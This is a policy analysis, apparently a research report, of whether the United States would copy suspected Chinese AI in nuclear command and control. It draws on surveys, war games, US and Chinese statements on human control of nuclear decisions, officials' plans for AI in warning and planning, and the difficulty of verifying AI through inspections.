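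Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask whether Britain should automate its own launch decisions. Their questions about spending and disarmament measured something closer to general alarm. Even a clear rise in support for defence spending would not have shown a wish to copy Russia, since someone who wants a larger budget may want more submarines or more troops in Estonia. Similarly, someone can support keeping British nuclear weapons and still want humans to control them. They did not put these questions to the MPs, because the survey had no room for them.

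The answers about accidents bear more directly on whether the United States would copy China. The public thought an accidental launch much more likely with a computer in charge. Americans might have the same worry about an American computer, although people may trust their own country's engineers more. The MPs did not share this fear, which Schwartz and Horowitz think may reflect greater faith in the testing a government would do before using such a system. If American officials share that faith, the risk of an accident would deter them less than it would deter the public.

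The experiments suggest that a government's motive for automating nuclear launch would be to make its threats more believable, rather than fear of falling behind. This gives it some reason to automate regardless of what its rival has done, but automating is much less attractive if the rival already has. In a game of chicken, if one driver has thrown out his steering wheel, a second driver who does the same makes the crash certain. If China and the United States both automated their threats over Taiwan, there might be no one on either side who could back down once fighting began.

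In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz advise nuclear-armed countries to strengthen their second-strike capabilities, which is a way of countering an adversary's automated launch. They say NATO members should not automate their own nuclear launches, because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and excessive trust in machines.

### What made players automate

Participants in a war game aren't limited to a list of answers, and some have chosen to automate. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes how 115 teams, with 580 players in total, played the same game at places including the Naval War College, Stanford University and Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71% of the players were American. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

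Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly varied whether each team had a cyberweapon that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, and whether the neighbour had one that could do the same to the team. In some games both sides had the cyberweapon, in some only one side did, and in some neither did.

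Schneider and colleagues report that many of the vulnerable teams decided to delegate launch authority to lower-level commanders or to automate it. They quote several of these plans but don't say how many teams made them. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour it had done so.

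These teams feared that their launch orders would not get through. The briefing mentioned no automation by the neighbour, so they were not copying it. Their reasoning was closer to the Soviet reasoning behind Perimeter. A suspected Chinese cyberweapon aimed at American nuclear command might therefore create more pressure to automate than suspected Chinese automation would.

Vulnerability also made players cautious. On vulnerable teams without their own cyberweapon, about 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said their vulnerability led to more restraint with nuclear weapons. No team without a cyberweapon used nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 21% of the teams that had a cyberweapon and were not vulnerable used them.

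Players tended to trust their own cyberweapon more than they feared their neighbour's, although the briefing described the two in nearly identical words. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without a cyberweapon included one in their plans. These players were more inclined to exaggerate their own capabilities, whereas the hypothesis about China assumes that Americans would exaggerate a rival's, as they did in the 1950s.

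Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the vulnerability extreme. They say a single cyberattack could probably stop all launches only if a country's command system were highly centralised and had very few backups. They recommend spreading the network out and adding more message routes, which would counter the threat without automating anything. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), a follow-up by Schneider, adds that such networks survive attacks better but cost more and are less efficient. A government might therefore be tempted to automate because automation looked cheaper.

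### Not knowing what AI a rival has

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has come closest to testing the effect of uncertainty. Its *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. They played a country whose ally had a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. In each game, one group received an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had integrated AI into its national security system. The other group knew that the rival had AI but not how the rival used it.

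The rival escalated over three rounds, from a standoff to limited missile strikes and then to attacks on airfields, ports and early-warning radars. Uncertainty about the rival's AI did not significantly change how players handled the first round or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was in later rounds. In the third round, players who lacked information about the AI chose a stronger conventional response. They argued that escalating quickly might prevent a longer and worse fight.

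With so few players, the games could easily have missed a real effect. If each group had 14 or 15 people, the share answering yes to a yes-or-no question would have to differ between groups by about 50 percentage points for a standard test to detect the difference four times out of five. Players in the same room also discussed their decisions, so their answers were not independent, which makes even the statistically significant result less certain than it looks.

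The games also gave players no opportunity to match the rival. Players chose from a menu of diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses to the immediate crisis, whereas a government would put AI into its nuclear command over years of budgeting and testing. The players who lacked information said they wanted both sides to understand each other's AI better, because they thought this would make the crisis more stable. If the rival were willing to provide such information, the pressure to match might fall.

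### Support for autonomous weapons when rivals have them

Surveys about conventional weapons have come closer to asking about matching a rival. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans opposed "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. Horowitz later repeated a version of her question in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). He told some participants to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Carpenter criticised these additions in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016).

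In a 2018 lecture, Horowitz said Americans also became more supportive of autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries were developing them. He said their moral qualms went away when they learned that American adversaries were already deploying them, according to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News.

This is the most direct evidence that a rival's weapons can make the public want the same kind, but the report gives no figures. The weapons were also not nuclear, and participants were told that rivals were definitely building them. Opposition was still widespread in December 2020, when a poll in 28 countries found 62% against autonomous weapons and 21% in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong*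 (2021).

In a newer study, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and found no significant effect on support for using autonomous weapons. This is some evidence against the idea that a more powerful enemy makes people less scrupulous, but an aggressive state need not have autonomous weapons of its own. Chinese participants were more supportive than those in the other countries.

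*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026 about six military uses of AI, from advice on non-lethal tasks to lethal force without human control. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. If attitudes to nuclear command follow the same pattern, Americans would resist copying a Chinese dead hand much more than copying Chinese warning software.

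People with hawkish views on foreign policy and Europeans who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, which surprised the researchers. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. That would be consistent with wanting to keep up with rivals, but a correlation cannot show that a rival's weapons caused the support.

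### An experiment on matching China

None of this research shows how American officials would react to doubtful evidence about China. Schwartz and Horowitz studied British reactions to Russia. The automated system in their scenario was part of an attempt to seize territory, whereas a Chinese dead hand might be meant only to guarantee retaliation. They also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, which removed the uncertainty the hypothesis depends on. They later pointed out that a government could bluff about such a system and would be very unlikely to share its source code to prove it wasn't bluffing.

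The public's reactions are often a good guide to those of elites. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which the two groups responded in the same direction over 98% of the time. But the MPs did not clearly share the public's reaction on two of the three questions about Russia's automated threat, so public reactions may be a less reliable guide to elite ones on nuclear automation.

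A direct test would give Americans an intelligence briefing about one of two Chinese systems, either AI that sorts warning data or a computer that can order a launch. The briefing would have four versions:

- US agencies are confident that China has the system.
- They are confident that China does not have it.
- They cannot tell.
- They report that China is adding missiles, and do not mention the system.

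Participants would then decide whether the United States should build the same kind of system, counter it with hardened communications or more survivable forces, or leave its nuclear command as it is. They would need to know what each option cost, since people readily support weapons when no cost is mentioned. They would also say how long engineers should test an American system before the military uses it, because suspicion about China might lead officials to rush a purchase they already wanted to make.

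The effect of suspicion would be the difference in answers between people who read that the agencies cannot tell whether China has the system and people who read that China does not have it. Suppose 45% of the first group and 40% of the second wanted the United States to use AI to sort warning data. Only the extra 5 points would count as matching, since 40% wanted the AI even when told China did not have it. If the news about missiles also raised support to 45%, the likely cause would be general fear of China rather than its AI in particular.

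Reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,500 people in each of the eight groups, or 12,000 in all. A 9-point difference, like the one among British MPs, would take about 430 per group. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but not enough people who have worked on nuclear command. Former officials could each read several versions of the briefing, as the MPs did, although they might then guess what the researchers were looking for.

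A war game could follow the decision through several years of budgets and let China respond. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent how wargames can map AI nuclear dangers* urges governments and funders to pay for more experimental games on AI and nuclear decisions. They would need to run many, since Schneider and colleagues played their game in 11 settings and still averaged fewer than 30 teams for each of their four conditions.

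## What is driving AI into US nuclear command

American officials say openly that they want AI in NC3. They mostly cite their own ageing equipment, the amount of data their sensors collect and the speed of incoming missiles. They also cite China's weapons and its general progress in AI, but hardly ever AI in China's nuclear command.

Officials do not always give their real reasons, and secret intelligence about China could be influencing them, so their actions are better evidence of their motives than their speeches.

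### The rules

The main American rule began in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, proposed that the government promise to keep AI out of those decisions. He told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would want to use AI that way. He said a version got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because the officials had "bigger fish to fry".

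The review requires a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year. The Pentagon gave up launch automation easily because it did not want it, so the commitment is weak evidence of how officials would behave if they did want it.

Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal year 2025 allows AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a summary by the campaign group Encode. It also encourages using AI to support decisions, such as by combining data from sensors and intelligence. But under the act, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions"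 in carrying out a president's order.

Pranay Vaddi, the former National Security Council official, thinks this principle goes beyond the Nuclear Posture Review by requiring a human at each decision about execution, including any that a president delegates to a commander in the field. On that reading, an American copy of Perimeter's command rockets, which could launch missiles without their local crews, might violate the principle even if the president had given the order.

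The 2026 act added little on nuclear command. The Institute for Law & AI highlights five of its AI provisions, including a committee on the future of AI and a framework for assessing models, but none is specific to NC3.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The wording came largely from a Democratic bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The House version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but it was not yet law, and a ban will bind the Pentagon only if the final act includes it.

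| Rule | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy, which a president can change | Informing the president and carrying out the order |
| Defence act for 2025 | Statement of policy in a law | Weapons' functions, checks that an order is genuine, human steps in carrying it out |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | None unless enacted | The decision to launch or detonate |

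The Senate ban would still let an AI program choose targets, rank the options and recommend a strike, as long as a person made the decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill in June 2026 to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee did not adopt the targeting ban.

The Trump administration has loosened the rules on military AI but has not announced a change to the rule on nuclear weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon later took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. During that dispute a Pentagon spokesperson said that a human must still be in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. In June President Trump told the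 Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons.

The spokesperson's wording, as Vaddi reports it, covers the decision but not the work of informing the president. The omission may be shorthand, since General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, repeated the 2022 sentence almost word for word as recently as March 2025, in a statement that Hays quotes. If the narrower wording is deliberate, software could assemble the information the president receives about an attack, with no human checking it, and still comply with the policy.

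### What officials want AI to do

At a symposium in 2025, Air Force and Space Force officers described several ways AI could support nuclear command (TWZ, *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, 2025). Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force wanted software to predict failures, plan upgrades and spot trends in cybersecurity. Major General Ty Neuman, who directs plans at the command that runs the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for sending an order to the forces.

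Neuman said that a human operator could not work out which paths an enemy had compromised, because signals would be going in a hundred directions. He also wanted a human in the loop to make sure the transmitted data was right. That operator could check the message but not the route, so if the software picked a compromised link, the operator might find out only when the order failed to arrive.

Engineers can reduce the danger that an order won't get through by sending it along several routes. If each of three routes fails one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if the same program picks all three, an enemy who fools it once may block them all.

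American warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track launches, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects that would add AI. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections analysts might miss.

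Northrop's software is the easier of the two to check, because an operator can compare its output with the track on the screen. A system that finds connections people would have missed is valuable because people can't easily do that work themselves, which also makes its mistakes hard for them to spot.

Cotton wanted AI to support decisions by drafting options. In November 2024 he said he would rather take a couple of minutes than a couple of hours to answer a president who asked for something outside the prepared plans. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so a president deciding whether to launch before impact could use a plan that took two minutes to prepare but not one that took two hours. The tool might give the president more time to think, but it would also make available strikes that planners could not previously have prepared in time.

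No official in these accounts wants to automate nuclear launch. Cotton said in November 2024 that his headquarters did not have, and never would have, a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, said at the 2025 symposium that the human making the decision would always be the president.

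### Old equipment, more data and less time

Much of the American command system runs on analogue technology that engineers are only now replacing with digital equipment. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Air Force and Navy have to keep the old systems running while they develop and install new ones. The Congressional Budget Office expects NC3 to cost $154 billion over ten years, about a sixth of its $946 billion estimate for all US nuclear forces.

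The age of the equipment is a good reason to replace it but a weaker reason to buy AI, since a digital radio can replace an analogue one without any machine learning. Replacement does make AI possible, because software can't analyse data that a system does not record in digital form. Cotton's 2025 statement described the new digital engineering environment as an opportunity to bring AI into the nuclear systems. Adding AI also costs less while the government is already rebuilding a system than it would later.

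Officials most often cite the volume of data as the reason for using AI in particular. Neuman expected "so much data", and Cotton spoke of terabytes that would otherwise "hit the floor". Agahi writes that analysts may be unable to process the growing flow of satellite and radar data fast enough in a crisis. The data comes largely from American sensors, so the problem would exist even if China used no AI in its nuclear command.

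China adds to the demand for AI indirectly, through the missiles it fields, whatever software it uses to command them. Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, listed the main threats to American forces in a speech reported in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He said that rivals' cruise missiles, hypersonic gliders and weapons that pass through orbit required warning systems that share data with each other. Tracking more kinds of missile on more kinds of path takes more sensors, which produce more data to combine.

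Hypersonic weapons are also behind the worry about warning time. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) claims that they cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to under ten, because gliders manoeuvre around sensors and so get closer before anyone detects them.

That is more true of radar than of satellites. Infrared satellites can detect the heat of the rocket that launches a glider, as they can with any other launch. The main loss is the radar confirmation that normally follows about ten minutes later, and with it a clear idea of the target. The president might have nearly as much time as before but know less for most of it. AI could help by extracting more information from the satellite data, but it could not replace the independent check that radar provided.

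Time pressure is also the motive most likely to weaken human control. A commander with too much data can hire more analysts, but extra people may only slow things down when time is short.

### Rivalry with China

When Neuman said that without AI "we're going to lose," he seems to have meant that an American command system without it could not keep up with a modern war. The remark sounds like fear of a Chinese lead, but in the comments TWZ reports, he named no rival and went straight on to discuss processing speed and message routing.

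Correll has come closer to describing a race. He said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". This gives the United States a reason to hurry, but it differs from the matching hypothesis because it is about all of warfare and about being first. A government that accepted Correll's claim would want to move fast even if it were sure that China had nothing to match.

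His list of threats has five headings: cyberspace, attacks on satellites, the electromagnetic spectrum, new missiles, and supply chains. When he mentioned rival states' use of AI elsewhere in the speech, he was talking about deepfakes and influence campaigns. In his March 2026 statement to Congress, Correll called integrating AI critical to NC3, but he too left AI in Chinese nuclear command out of his account of the Chinese threat.

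Correll's silence in a public statement is limited evidence, because he may know things he can't disclose. But he was asking Congress to support his programmes, and a Chinese lead would have been a strong argument. In the 1950s, secrecy did not stop the Air Force from citing the Soviet lead it believed in. Correll could at least have said that China's progress worried him, without explaining how he knew about it.

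China's growing arsenal gives American planners another reason to want AI. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the United States has to deter two large nuclear powers and can't just double its force. If a mobile missile launcher has moved since the last satellite pass, planners may assign two or three warheads to be sure of destroying it. For 100 such launchers, better tracking could cut the warheads needed from as many as 300 to 100, and Vaddi suggests that conventional weapons might replace nuclear ones against some targets.

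In that case, the United States would use AI as a substitute for warheads, to counter Chinese missiles rather than to copy Chinese software. Chinese scholars fear this use of AI most.

### A race or a back seat

In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reported that nuclear AI at the Pentagon was "clearly taking a back seat" to other uses, although work on it had not stopped. This is hard to reconcile with Daryl Kimball's description of three militaries "racing" to put AI into nuclear command.

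Scharre and Depp's judgement is the more specific of the two, and the budget somewhat supports it. Congress provided $593.8 million for Strategic Command's operations in 2026, only $250,000 more than the Pentagon requested. In 1956, the Senate voted the Air Force nearly $1 billion more than the administration wanted. The comparison is rough, because most money for nuclear command is in the armed services' budgets, and cheap software might not show up in those or in Strategic Command's. Still, if Congress had been alarmed about a gap in nuclear command, it would probably have added more than $250,000.

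Most of the evidence for a race concerns AI as a whole. AI Frontiers quotes the Trump administration's National Security Strategy as saying that AI "will decide the future", and notes that many Americans called the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment". It argues that this race makes war more likely but does not affect nuclear launch decisions. It says armed forces need AI to find moving targets in conventional wars, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners chose long ago.

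This is true of cities and silos, but not of mobile launchers, the moving targets Vaddi has in mind. Cotton also wants new options within minutes, which a list fixed long ago can't provide.

The general AI race could bring AI into nuclear command without anyone deciding to put it there. Planning and intelligence analysis, which Scharre and Depp describe as the Pentagon's AI priorities, also inform the people who would advise a president in a nuclear crisis. If analysts use AI to judge what Chinese forces are doing in the Taiwan Strait, its conclusions will be in the briefing when the discussion turns to nuclear weapons. AI can therefore gain influence over nuclear decisions even while nuclear AI projects remain a low priority. Rivalry with China would be part of the cause, but not suspicion that China uses AI in its nuclear command.

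Their assessment may also be going out of date, because the Defense Innovation Unit's plan to combine warning and intelligence data became public three months later, in September.

### What holds adoption back

Presidents have a personal reason to refuse launch automation, since it would take the most important decision of their lives away from them. AI Frontiers considers this reason decisive under every kind of government and argues that Xi Jinping, who alone can order a Chinese launch, would be even less willing to give up the decision. It concludes that no government is likely to delegate it, now or later.

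Leaders may not always insist on making the launch decision themselves. Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger, and by some accounts leaders could have switched one on in a crisis. Players in war games also chose to delegate or automate launch decisions once they thought their orders might not get through. A president has strong reason to keep the decision but might be more willing to give it up if he or she didn't expect to survive long enough to make it, although the United States has prepared for the loss of its leaders with successors and backup command posts.

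The wish to keep control is a much weaker limit on the use of AI for decision support. A president who relies on AI for warnings, options and forecasts of China's next move still has full authority, and may even feel more in command.

Certification is probably the biggest obstacle for warning software. The Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, apply a standard called nuclear surety. Hays describes it as leaving "no margin for error", and it is hard to show that software comes close to meeting it. As a rule of thumb, if a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. To show at that confidence that it mistakes fewer than one in 10,000 harmless signals for a missile, they need 30,000 tests without an error. With 100 harmless heat sources a day, running those tests would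 take 300 days.

Missed attacks are even harder to test for, because engineers don't have 30,000 recordings of nuclear attacks to run through the program. They would have to use simulations and test launches, neither of which would show how the program performs against an enemy trying to deceive it. A significant update to the program could mean starting the testing again.

Liang reports that this year's budget request would cut the Pentagon's office for operational testing by two-thirds, while the Senate's draft would make the same office check that autonomous systems and military AI work under realistic conditions. A smaller office could still hold back a bad program, but it would take longer, which would give a commander in a hurry a better excuse to bypass it.

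Bureaucracy slows adoption too. The head of Strategic Command leads the NC3 enterprise and has a dedicated centre to help, but Hays complains that too many responsibilities are still divided among other organisations. An attempt to rush a copy of a Chinese system into use would face the same delays.

Military culture both discourages and encourages the use of AI. Officers who have trained for years to carry out a president's order see no need for a machine to do it, and their jokes about *WarGames* suggest that they find the idea embarrassing as well as dangerous. But they also admire tools that work. Correll wants to turn promising demonstrations into capabilities that "a commander refuses to deploy without". That is a natural aim for a military leader, but a commander who relied on software that much would find it very hard to overrule it or switch it off.

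Public opinion matters mainly for launch automation. AI Frontiers cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time, and predicts that any leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war would lose office. Most voters would never hear about a program that merges satellite and radar data, and those who did might approve of fewer false alarms.

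### What could speed it up

Contractors have an interest in selling AI to a part of the government that is replacing most of its equipment. Agahi says Northrop's software is meant to reduce false tracks, which would be worthwhile even without a Chinese threat. A company with a less useful product would have more reason to bring up China, much as a Convair executive took his doubts about Soviet missile tests to Senator Symington.

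Some suppliers have instead slowed the military's adoption of AI, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth's order is meant to stop them from doing so. If suppliers must accept any lawful use, their contracts can't rule out uses that the law allows, so the law's own limits matter more. The human-in-the-loop rule is mostly policy, which a president could drop without asking Congress. Whether the Senate's ban becomes law is therefore more important than it looks, even though the ban would forbid something the Pentagon says it doesn't want.

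Congress is pushing for both faster modernisation and tighter rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes a Congress that wants to protect and accelerate nuclear programmes but does not trust the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to carry them out. At Correll's October 2025 confirmation hearing before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025), a senator told him he would need to continue Cotton's plan for developing NC3 technology. The committee's draft bill for 2027 urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI in the same part that would ban AI from launch decisions.

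In a crisis, a commander would be under great pressure to use a promising tool that was still being tested. The 2026 war with Iran makes this easier to imagine. AI Frontiers reports that American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, with AI helping to sort and assign them. Officers who relied on such tools there will probably expect them elsewhere.

Agahi cites a strike during the war as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The strike hit a school in Minab on 28 February and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. People might not have time to learn from a similar mistake in nuclear warning.

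A leaked estimate would test the hypothesis most directly. Even if it said only that "we cannot exclude an automated response system", which is true of almost any secretive nuclear state, that would be enough for a headline. Officials would find it hard to reassure people because they have no evidence, comparable to photographs of empty airfields, to disprove the suspicion. The best public evidence against it is a study, cited by AI Frontiers, of more than 9,000 requests by the Chinese military for AI-related work, none of which mentioned nuclear decisions. A sceptical senator would reply that China would not advertise such a project.

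A leak would most likely speed up work on warning and decision-support tools, which already have supporters and designs, and money for modernisation is available. Politicians who wanted to look responsive could bring delivery forward by two years without changing any rule about human control, most easily by cutting testing.

### Whether the United States is copying China

Nothing in the public record suggests that the United States is copying China when it adopts AI for support uses. Any organisation that has old equipment and faces hostile hackers would want such software. Chinese and other foreign hackers are part of the reason for better cyber defence, but the United States is responding to attacks on its networks, not to the software China runs on its own.

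For warning and decision support, the other motives are strong enough to explain what the United States is doing. The uses that officials describe address American problems with false tracks, unread data and slow planning. General rivalry in AI has probably made officials keener to adopt it and may have made them move faster. Showing that the United States copied China would require evidence of a decision that changed after a report about Chinese nuclear command, such as an earlier delivery date, a waived test or a requirement that cited a Chinese system. No such decision is public, though some could exist in secret.

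The closest thing to an open wish to match rivals is Vaddi's comment on AI for finding submarines, a technology outside the command system. He said that the United States would not give it up, and would want to "keep pace or be better at it than other countries". He was speaking for himself, and he thinks the United States is already well ahead in this area.

The evidence is against the United States copying suspected Chinese launch automation. The situation in the summer of 2024 was close to the one in the hypothesis. China had rejected American proposals to limit AI in nuclear decisions, and The Washington Times was reporting concern about a Chinese automated response system. At an August press briefing, Cotton said that visitors to his headquarters would not see a WOPR, the computer that controls nuclear missiles in the film WarGames, and that he hoped rivals understood the danger too.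 The statement that China and Russia might not keep humans in control was the newspaper's summary, not a quotation from Cotton, so he was not necessarily endorsing the suspicion.

He was worried about China's arsenal, and said at the same briefing that his command was studying whether to put more warheads on its land-based missiles and that the American force might have to grow. A few months later Congress wrote the principle of human action into the defence act for 2025.

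The suspicion in 2024 rested on weak evidence, so it was a mild test of whether the United States would match China. A confident intelligence report during a confrontation over Taiwan would be a much harder test. But the American military did not want launch automation before the suspicion arose, and Lowther and McGiffin's earlier proposal for an American dead hand had not persuaded it. Anyone citing a Chinese system to argue for an American one would have to convince the officers who run nuclear command that they need one.

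## Whether declarations or inspections could settle the doubt

Satellite photographs settled doubts about the missile gap, but they cannot show what a computer program does. If American intelligence cannot find out how China uses AI in its nuclear command, only a Chinese declaration or an inspection could reduce the doubt. The Chinese government has made several statements about human control of weapons since 2021. Neither China nor the United States has publicly offered to let the other inspect a command post.

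### From the 2022 pledge to Shenzhen

China began with general wording, writing in a December 2021 paper for the United Nations that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. Saalman points out that China did not specify which systems were relevant. The American pledge of 2022, which Britain and France echoed, was explicitly about nuclear weapons.

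American officials then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from Beijing, Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk. In May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department publicly asked China and Russia to make one, and American and Chinese officials held talks on AI the same month. The Americans say Beijing declined, but on 16 November Xi joined Biden in affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

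Vaddi counts this as a win but would not call it an agreement, because each government just put the same sentence in its own summary of the meeting. The sentence was also much narrower than the American pledge, since it left out informing the leader and carrying out the order. Xi may not have consented to a broader one.

A year later, China's white paper on arms control returned to the older wording, saying that humans should take "ultimate responsibility" for military AI and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, without singling out nuclear weapons. China has also not joined the 63 countries that endorsed the 2024 Blueprint for Action, an international text on military AI that stresses human control over nuclear use.

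Official contact resumed slowly under President Trump. Neither government explicitly mentioned technology issues in its summary of his May 2026 visit to Beijing, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) They also planned a channel for reporting AI incidents. In its summary, China added that AI "must be kept under human control".

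The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. At the same gathering Trump rejected global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

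### What each text leaves open

| Text | What people must keep | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| China, December 2021 | Control of "relevant weapon systems" and the ability to suspend them | Which systems are relevant |
| United States, 2022 | A part in every action critical to informing the president and carrying out the order | AI in any of those actions, if a person also takes part |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in warning, in drafting options and in sending the order |
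| China, November 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility" and control of "relevant weapons systems" | Whether nuclear weapons are relevant, and whether command software is part of a weapon system |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | Involvement in major military operations | What counts as major, and as involvement |

All five texts would allow a Chinese warning centre to use AI to merge satellite and radar data, as long as an officer reads the result. This is the use China is most likely to have or be testing. Even if Beijing kept its promises, Americans would learn nothing from them about AI in early warning.

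The 2024 sentence also leaves room for automated launch. A government with an automatic trigger like the one Soviet engineers proposed could argue that a human controlled the decision, because a leader made it when he turned the system on. The American wording of 2022 is harder to get around because it also requires a person to take part in carrying out the order.

The 2025 white paper may be less of a retreat than it seems, since it covers military AI in general and may just repeat language from 2021. Saalman treats the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift, not as proof that Xi has withdrawn his endorsement. She says much the same of the United States, which did not publish a new review of its nuclear posture in 2025.

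### Why inspections are hard to agree on

Governments could in principle back up a promise with inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that they seldom do because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating also shows a rival where a country is weak. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off without the weapons. Iraq's government faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when it feared that weapons inspectors would help its enemies choose targets. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites the paper in its plans for work on AI and nuclear risk.

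Finding nothing is more reassuring when inspectors have enough access that they would probably have found a system if it existed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American officials think there is a 15% chance that China has automated its launch decision, and inspectors find no such system. If the inspectors had a 90% chance of finding a system that was there, the officials should lower their estimate to 1.7%. With a 50% chance, the estimate should fall to 8%, and with a 10% chance, to just under 14%.

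A middling inspection could still be useful. In the earlier example, a government could copy, counter or do nothing, and doing nothing was best if it put the chance that China was using AI in nuclear command below 10%. An inspection that lowered this estimate from 15% to 8% would remove the case for a response. But if China could safely allow only the weakest inspection, the inspection would change almost nothing.

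For some weapons, inspectors can tell whether a treaty bans them without learning much else. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors told them apart without opening the missile, using a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

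Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to understand what happens inside neural networks, but they cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

### What an inspector would need to see

Suppose Beijing invited American inspectors to a warning centre to confirm that the AI there only advises. The table lists what the inspectors would have to establish and why Beijing might refuse.

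| Question | Evidence needed | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Can the software send an order without an officer? | Wiring and network plans, including those of backup posts | Which links to cut |
| Is the program on display the one in use? | Repeated checks of the program at every post | Where the posts are |
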